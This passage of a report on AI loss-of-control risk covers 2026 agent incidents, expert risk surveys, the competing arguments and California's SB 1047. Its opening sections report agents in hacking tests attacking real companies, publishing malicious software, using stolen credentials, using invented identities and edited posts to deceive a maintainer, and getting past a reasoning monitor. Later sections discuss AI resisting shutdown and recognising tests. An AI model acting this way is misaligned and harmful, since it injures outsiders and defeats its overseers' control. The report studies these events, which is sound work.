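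Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and continued. An internal research model broke into another company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

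Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models apparently believed that everything they attacked was simulated. It changed its mind in September, and now says it relied too heavily on the models' own statements in judging what they had believed. By September it had also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and had searched about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious.

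The change resulted from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack and altered the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it kept attacking at much the same rate. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified finishing its task and had been reckless about the consequences.

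In a simulation of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, always after stating that the setting was simulated, which in this case was true. Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. A monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Other safeguards, including those on Anthropic's released models, would have blocked the attack. Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated, hidden their actions or pursued any goal beyond the exercise.

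A similar incident took place at AISI, which had given agents internet access for a hacking exercise, so the agents did not escape either. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

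AISI found no resulting harm and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

### Do the incidents answer the sceptics?

These incidents happened during tests too. Researchers had asked the agents to hack something, removed safeguards and sometimes set impossible tasks. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, rejects the idea that the OpenAI agents rebelled. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* acknowledges several of these mitigating facts but argues that describing the event as anything less than "a misaligned AI going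 rogue" misses the point.

Woodward is right that the agents showed no sign of malice, but a law against loss of control need not depend on malice. SB 1047 covered some kinds of grave harm by a model acting with limited human oversight. An agent could do such harm without malice, for example by shutting down a hospital's computers to improve its test score. Part of the complaint about contrived tests also doesn't apply to these incidents, because nobody put Hugging Face in the exercise as a temptation, and the people who had to deal with the consequences had not agreed to take part.

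The sceptics were largely right about method. An incident has no control group, and Anthropic's first explanation was wrong because the company took a model's account of itself at face value. Anthropic corrected the explanation by running the kind of controlled comparison that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for.

No one knows how often agents would behave like this in ordinary use. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely when nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. The German wiki case is a partial exception, if only because OpenAI compared it to earlier misalignment rather than to the Hugging Face attack.

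### From incidents to catastrophe

None of these incidents was a full loss of control. AISI's staff ended their incident within an hour of finding it, and OpenAI stopped its agents once it understood what they were doing. On the scale proposed by Stix and colleagues, these events look like deviations, the mildest grade, though the attack on Hugging Face may come close to the next grade. OpenAI's slowness to notice is more troubling. Its agents were active on the second message board for eleven days before the decisive alert, and a more capable or more destructive group could do a great deal in that time.

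Some evidence concerns how near the larger danger is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that models will speed up AI research, which is the route to recursive self-improvement. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July 2026 was low. METR also thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

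One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". European regulators are still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to their questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The incidents show that current agents can get past technical barriers, coordinate in large numbers and harm outsiders when no human has told them to. No published account describes a model that kept its own goal from one task to the next, or one that people tried and failed to stop. To threaten humanity's survival, an AI system would probably need both lasting goals of its own and the ability to resist being stopped. Whether future models will have them can only be predicted.

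## How likely do experts think loss of control is, and why do they disagree?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, range from effectively zero to 99%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, attributes the low figure to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and the high one to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. ("P(doom)" is slang for such a personal estimate.) Estimates from surveys of larger groups fall in between. Most of these surveys cover extinction or mass death, and few cover loss of control, which could happen without either.

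### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023, the best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Each participant who reached the topic of extinction saw one of three questions. The general version was about the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version added a limit of 100 years. The third was about the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and it comes closest to loss of control because it leaves out misuse.

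Among the 1,321 people who answered the general version, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. The version about control had a median of 10%, even though extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction through AI of any kind. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

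A median also hides changes at the extremes. In the previous survey, in 2022, researchers divided their probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%. But *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) found that the share of researchers who gave that outcome at least a 50% chance had risen from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

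Grace and colleagues invited about 20,000 researchers to take part in their 2023 survey, and roughly one in seven did. About 40% of those who answered saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If all the others thought the chance was lower than that, the true share among everyone invited would be about 6%, and if they all thought it was at least 10%, the share would be about 92%. Neither extreme is plausible, but we cannot tell from the survey where the profession stands between them.

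Worried researchers may have been more willing to reply, and some sceptics did stay away. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, one of the claims sceptics dispute.

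Who is surveyed can matter even more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to nearly the same question from the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event began, their median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. People who choose to attend an event about AI and extinction are not typical, and AI had also improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys.

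### Forecasters and the 2026 panel

Researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which supplied the definition of catastrophe used earlier, therefore compared experts' forecasts with those of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament ran from June through October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The results came out in 2023. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part.

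In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Participants spent months reading each other's arguments, with prizes for persuasion as well as accuracy. The organisers had hoped for a consensus, but according to Astral Codex Ten, the participants didn't reach one.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term predictions can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The median expert expected a model to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035, but models reached that standard in 2025. This is a reason to trust both groups less about the speed of AI progress, but it does not show that either was wrong about extinction. The institute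 will not be able to test even its medium-term risk forecasts until 2030.

The institute then ran a smaller experiment with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Over the next thousand years, and with the outcome widened to include a major fall in population or very low well-being, the figures were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing and the kind of harm. Many of the sceptics saw risks from AI but thought the worst would take longer than a lifetime or would stop short of extinction.

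The newest large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), conducted in May and June 2026. AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one.

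| Group and year of survey | Harm caused by AI | Deadline | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | Death of over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2% |
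| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | Death of over a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 10% |

These rows do not form a trend, because the harms, deadlines and people all differ. Within the 2026 panel, a later deadline raises the median in the rapid world, from 1% for 2030 to 10% for 2100. The panel's figures also include misuse and military accidents, so they do not directly measure loss of control.

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The 50-death threshold is close to the one in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Members of the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

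The panel finished a month before the attack on Hugging Face. In September, several researchers at AI companies published higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10% (Slashdot, *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a longstanding safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has also given a figure of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

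These people see unreleased models and know things the panel does not. They also chose to speak, so their estimates are weak evidence of what their colleagues think. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But someone can want a slowdown because of jobs or cyberattacks and still think extinction very unlikely.

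### What the main camps argue

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think disaster is nearly certain if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. They argue in their 2025 book that developers adjust a model's weights until it behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it, and that many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. They think a superintelligence with goals its developers did not intend would have a use for the land, energy and materials that people live on, and that if people failed to stop it, they would not get a second try.

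Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a superintelligent machine would almost certainly kill everyone if anyone built it. A person can accept this and still expect humanity to survive because nobody will build one. The best objection is that they are too certain about what would happen if someone did. Training does shape behaviour, as OpenAI showed when it greatly reduced its o3 model's covert actions in tests, and developers can correct mistakes along the way if progress is gradual. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method can work on every system too weak to resist and then fail on the first one strong enough to do so.

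Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also fear extinction but think people can still reduce the risk. In September 2026 they were among 22 signatories of a warning from a Cambridge University programme on AI science and policy. According to the Chinese news site Sina (2026), the signatories' central worry is that once AI takes over the research that produces better AI, a year of progress might fit into five weeks. They said that the "window for action may close" (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). Bengio has founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own.

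The weak point of this position is that no one knows much about what would reduce the risk. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers do not yet have clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. If he is right, Bengio and Hinton cannot be sure that better safeguards would reduce the danger to a tolerable level, and Yudkowsky and Soares cannot be sure that such safeguards would fail.

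Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions to govern AI as they have governed other powerful inventions. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless they are reformed. They want many kinds of defence against AI risks and consider resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

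However, slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. A drug, for example, has to pass through regulators and hospitals before it affects anyone. An AI agent needs only a connection to break into a network, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing and had no customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the attack shows the need for resilience, since better security at both companies would have stopped it.

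LeCun has long argued that the urge to dominate is a product of evolution, not of intelligence, and that machines will not have it unless someone builds it in. He also thinks language models lack much of what a machine needs to be truly intelligent. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies and was a marketing device from the start. On her view, a forecast of what "AI" will do to humanity has no clear subject.

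Software can do great damage without an urge to dominate, and lawmakers can regulate it without settling what intelligence is. LeCun's argument about motives has held up better than his doubts about ability, which recent progress has undermined. Conitzer notes that frontier systems can now program, do mathematics and research, and work coherently for long periods, which makes self-improvement plausible after decades of seeming futuristic.

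### Do capable systems acquire harmful goals?

The standard argument that AI systems will resist human control is called instrumental convergence. Whatever goal a system has, it is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on, has more money and computing power, and avoids interference. A system could resist shutdown without hating anyone or valuing its own life, because it cannot finish a task once someone has turned it off.

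Only 21% of the 111 AI experts Field surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, and those least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. Respondents fell into two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Sceptics aren't necessarily uninformed. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about the reasons for worrying, so familiarity with the arguments may be a result of concern as much as a cause. LeCun, for example, knows the argument well and rejects it. He expects engineers to give machines goals and limits together, as they do with other dangerous equipment.

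Experts disagree partly because they expect companies to build different kinds of systems. Gaining power would do little to help a model that answers one question at a time. An agent that works for weeks on a difficult project has to make plans, overcome obstacles and keep going, and developers reward it for doing so during training. Nobody has shown that this training produces goals that last from one project to the next. If it does, the argument from instrumental convergence becomes much harder to dismiss.

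### Could people stop them?

The most authoritative assessment of current systems is the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition appeared in February. Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The report found that no existing system was capable enough to cause a full loss of control, though some of the abilities that would make it possible were growing. It also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities may go undetected before release.

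This was a judgement about the systems of early 2026, not a forecast, and it came out five months before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack supports the claim about improvement and does not clearly contradict the rest, since OpenAI was able to stop its agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate focuses too much on intelligence and too little on power. They argue that a very clever system with no access to money, weapons or networks can do little, and that organisations already limit what powerful employees and machines can do, through measures such as audits, restricted access and emergency shut-offs. They add that defenders will have AI as well. People who expect loss of control reply that these limits work only if organisations keep them, and that competition pushes companies to loosen them because an agent with wide access and less supervision gets more work done.

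Control could also erode without a dramatic leap in ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets this out with a simple formula. Let C_AI(t) stand for the demands that AI's capabilities place on safeguards at time t, and C_control(t) for the strength of those safeguards on the same scale. The gap between them is

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

If C_AI grows faster than C_control, then dG/dt > 0 and the gap widens, even if growth is smooth. A widening gap can still be small, and safeguards that began far ahead might stay adequate for years. A larger problem is that nobody has a common scale for the two quantities, so the formula illustrates how gradual progress could be dangerous but can't be used to determine whether it is.

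### How fast will progress be?

Optimists and pessimists in the 2026 panel agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because safeguards, laws and habits take time to develop. The median expert's estimate of catastrophe by 2050 was five times as high in the rapid-progress scenario as in the slow one.

In November the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates for advanced AI much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, in *Q2.5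 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported that their dates had hardly changed.

The forecasters' main new evidence came from METR, which spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of tests about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this the forecasters calculated that AI's help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Under their own model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%.

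The estimate is less certain than the forecast built on it might suggest. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that METR's figure of 1.9 could be as low as 1.1 or as high as 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. At 1.1, the same calculation would make AI's contribution a speed-up of only 8%. METR also removed from the public version the evidence for its view that growth in training compute does not explain the change. The forecasters' record is mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

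Kapoor and colleagues doubt that such tests measure the right thing. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when success is easy to check and what it can do on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. METR's index consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable answers, so both findings can be true. They support different forecasts only if research depends heavily on open-ended work.

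Other experts expect a much slower pace than the AI Futures Project. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted when AI would beat nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050. The panellists answered in April and May, before METR published its study, but that study alone cannot explain a gap of more than twenty years.

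None of this is evidence about what goals a very capable system would have, or whether people could stop it. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, but METR's figures on speed are not evidence for or against that claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that faster progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe.

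### Will warnings come in time?

Some forecasters on the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Aviation and medicine became safer this way, and governments have begun to react. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would block an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, though both had already been released.

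Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a useful warning from the most dangerous AI system. An AI that meant to escape human control and understood its situation would have every reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. Researchers have found that models can often recognise when they are being tested, which makes this harder to rule out. But developers are unlikely to go directly from harmless systems to one that deceives everybody perfectly. Systems that are worse at deception should come first, and people have already caught some of these.

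A warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. The AI company employees who asked the US government for help in pacing progress wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. Even if all the companies have seen the same warning and would prefer to stop together, a company that believes its rivals will carry on may do the same.

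People may not agree on what counts as a warning, either. Rosenberg and colleagues asked concerned and sceptical participants to find events before 2030 that would most change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding, by METR or a similar body, that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' estimates implied that learning whether such a finding had been made would narrow the gap between the two groups, about 20 percentage points, by only about one point.

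## What did SB 1047 aim to prevent, and why was it vetoed?

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, Fortune (2024) reported. In late August the Assembly passed an amended version 49 to 15, and the Senate approved that version 29 to 9, according to two releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

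### Who mentioned extinction?

Legislative staff repeatedly raised existential risk. The state Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, called regulation "especially urgent" because of the existential risks that many people believe AI poses. It quoted both the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. It also reminded senators that in 2018 the Legislature had endorsed the Asilomar Principles, a list of 23 aims for AI drawn up at a conference the year before, and highlighted the principle that AI's risks are "potentially catastrophic or existential". The Legislature had therefore accepted the idea of existential risk from AI, at least on paper, five years before the campaign of 2023.

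The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), written for a June hearing, opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies. They warned of dangers such as deeper inequality, manipulation, and loss of control of autonomous AI, possibly resulting in "human extinction." Committee staff told members that the amended bill would provide strong oversight against loss of control.

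Only one of SB 1047's findings describes a danger, and that danger is narrow: people might use AI to create "novel threats to public safety and security", chiefly by making biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. The finding begins with the condition that AI is "not properly subject to human controls", but the harm it describes is misuse.

Before the veto, Wiener also warned only of lesser harms. In his statement for the June analysis, he wrote about medicine, wildfire forecasting and the "hard lessons" of letting earlier technologies grow unchecked, but named no particular catastrophe. In August, his office's press releases listed cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and "automated crime". He spoke of "the future of the planet" only after the veto.

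Some of his allies had larger fears. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous supporters of the bill, describes its purpose as reducing the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes". The bill's three sponsors were Economic Security California Action, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the extinction statement. Yet in the support letter that Assembly staff quoted, the fund wrote about the safety of Californians and the nation's security. According to CalMatters (2024), Ari Kagan, the co-founder of an AI company, told lawmakers that the bill was necessary to prevent a disaster like Chernobyl or Three Mile Island. Those accidents were serious, but neither threatened humanity's survival.

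Fear of extinction helped produce SB 1047, and staff told legislators this. It is unknown how many of them voted for the bill for that reason.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, complained that it forced developers to write "speculative fiction" about machines running amok. Senate staff answered that leading researchers and executives had publicly said otherwise, and quoted the extinction statement and Geoffrey Hinton. This fairly answered the charge that the sponsors had made the danger up, but it did not show that the danger was real. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, criticised the bill in a letter published in August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) for addressing hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination.

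### Which models and which harms?

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", defined as those trained using more than 10^26 operations, where that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. In April Wiener explained that the largest existing models had probably used only about 10^25 operations. The bill therefore applied to no model then known to exist. Tests suggested that the largest models were not yet dangerous in the relevant ways but showed "warning signs", so Wiener thought it prudent to start testing at the next order of magnitude.

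From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but not the $100 million cost threshold, which would only have risen with inflation. A model exactly at both thresholds would cost one dollar per 10^18 operations. If computing power cost half that much, a developer could use almost 2 × 10^26 operations without being covered. Assembly staff noted this problem and said the Legislature might have to lower the cost threshold.

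A company could also create a new covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on new data), if this used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A company that fell short of either threshold took on no duties as a developer. Assembly staff doubted that the original developer could keep a model safe through that much retraining by other people. They noted that OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, which are short pieces of text. A leaked estimate put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

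The California Legislature defined critical harm as any of the following, if a covered model or a version derived from it "caused or materially enabled" the harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
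- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, if its conduct causes death, serious injury or loss of property and would be one of certain crimes if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The final bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. An earlier draft had more broadly excluded any harm that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. Assembly staff pointed out that this might exempt an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, since its creator could have used a knife instead. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, the Action Fund's lawyer, explains that the final wording would still cover a model that pieced together obscure virology papers to help someone release a bioweapon.

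Under two other exclusions, a developer was not responsible if its model had not materially contributed to other software's ability to cause the harm, or if the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled the harm.

### The clause on autonomous conduct

The clause about a model acting with limited oversight is the closest SB 1047 comes to addressing loss of control, but the two ideas overlap only partly. The clause could cover an agent that blacked out a city in an afternoon, did $500 million in damage and then obeyed an order to stop, even though nobody had lost control of it for long. But a model that copied itself to computers its developer could not reach, and then waited, would not have caused a critical harm.

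The waiting model might still have triggered a report to the state, because the bill defined a safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in certain ways, including the escape of a model's weights and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. Gradual loss of control would have been harder to catch, since it might involve neither a crime nor a safety incident.

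Legislators changed the bill's comparison with human crime several times. The April version covered any conduct that would be criminal "if done by a human". The June version required a serious or violent felony and assumed that the human had the necessary state of mind. The final version required a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and no longer stated that assumption. A court would have had to decide whether to imagine a human with a guilty mind or look for an equivalent in the model. Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests that finding an equivalent would be hard, since the company had to revise its first account of what its own model had believed.

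### What developers would have had to do

Several duties under the bill began before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers with large resources, and had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. A full shutdown meant stopping training, the model and all derived versions, where the developer controlled them. The developer first had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

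SB 1047 did not require developers to be able to shut down a model once it had spread beyond their machines. Assembly staff cited this limit to reassure programmers who share open models that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". But the limit also made the shutdown requirement much less useful against loss of control, because the ability to shut down a model matters most after it has spread.

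The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol before training. The protocol had to set out precautions that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care, describe how the developer would test for critical harm, and state when it would shut the model down. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. It also had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to create another covered model in a dangerous way, which is the closest the bill came to covering recursive self-improvement. The developer had to publish a redacted copy, review the protocol every year, and put senior staff in charge of carrying it out.

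Before releasing a trained model or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, developers would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm. They would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to install safeguards and ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, developers could not have released the model or used it for those other purposes.

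This was the strongest provision in the bill, but it did not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing evaluation. The duties on security and reasonable care, which began before training, would have been more relevant to a case like that.

From 2026, a developer would have had to hire an outside auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer would also have had to report any safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened.

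The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to establish who a customer was, how they were paying and whether they intended to train a covered model, whenever the customer used enough computing power to train one. The companies would have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

The bill's whistleblower protections were unusually broad. Under the bill, developers could not stop employees from telling the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or punish them for it, even if the employer had broken no law and the model was too small to be covered. "Employees" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The bill also required developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

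The Attorney General could have sued a developer for a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost just over $100 million to train, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a first violation and about $30 million for later ones. These penalties would have applied only when a violation had caused injury, death, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A court could also have awarded damages, including punitive damages, or ordered a developer to stop a violation before any harm occurred.

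A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. Carelessness across the industry could therefore have lowered the standard for every developer, although the bill made none of these factors conclusive.

### How the amendments changed the bill

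The version senators considered in April was considerably stricter. A developer could avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination", meaning it could reasonably rule out that its model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability. A developer that could not do this could not train the model if there was an unreasonable risk that a person, "or the covered model itself", might use the model's abilities to cause critical harm. The June amendments removed both provisions. After that, SB 1047 restricted what developers could do with a dangerous model but did not forbid them to train one.

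The California Chamber of Commerce called the determination a "catch-22" because a developer would have to judge a model's safety before training it but could only test it by training it. Senate staff replied that a developer only had to consider whether it could make the determination, and could proceed with precautions if it could not. Assembly staff agreed with the chamber that judging a model before it existed was confusing. They also saw little sense in a law that treated very large models as risky and then exempted some of them.

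| | April 2024 | June 2024, after committee amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training despite an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban, but precautions required | No ban, but precautions required |
| Standard of safety | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, or take precautions | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Main overseer | New Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | Attorney General, with an existing agency and a nine-member board |
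| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Certificate required before release from 2028 | Annual audit from 2026, no certificate required |
| Statements of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | No penalty of perjury |

Most of the changes in the last column came in mid-August, when Wiener accepted amendments in response to industry. Calvin describes the change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" as a recognition that nobody can foresee every harm. Brookings judged that "reasonable assurance" probably demanded more of developers, but that courts have hundreds of years of precedent for "reasonable care", so the change probably made the safety standard less rigorous and the law more certain. The bill had already stated that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", so critics who said that developers would have to prove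 their models safe were exaggerating even before the change.

The amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new office for these models, and gave its most important jobs (updating the compute threshold, issuing safety guidance and making rules for auditors) to the Government Operations Agency. Kagan told CalMatters that losing the division weakened the bill, though he still supported it. The amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or imminent risk. Before that, the state could have fined a company for ignoring its safety protocol even if nothing had gone wrong. Under the final text, it would usually have had to wait for harm or imminent risk, or seek a court order.

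The August amendments strengthened the bill in one respect. They required developers to publish redacted copies of their protocols and audit reports instead of sending them to the division. Outsiders could then have compared companies' plans, which would have made up for some of the lost supervision.

### The case for and against

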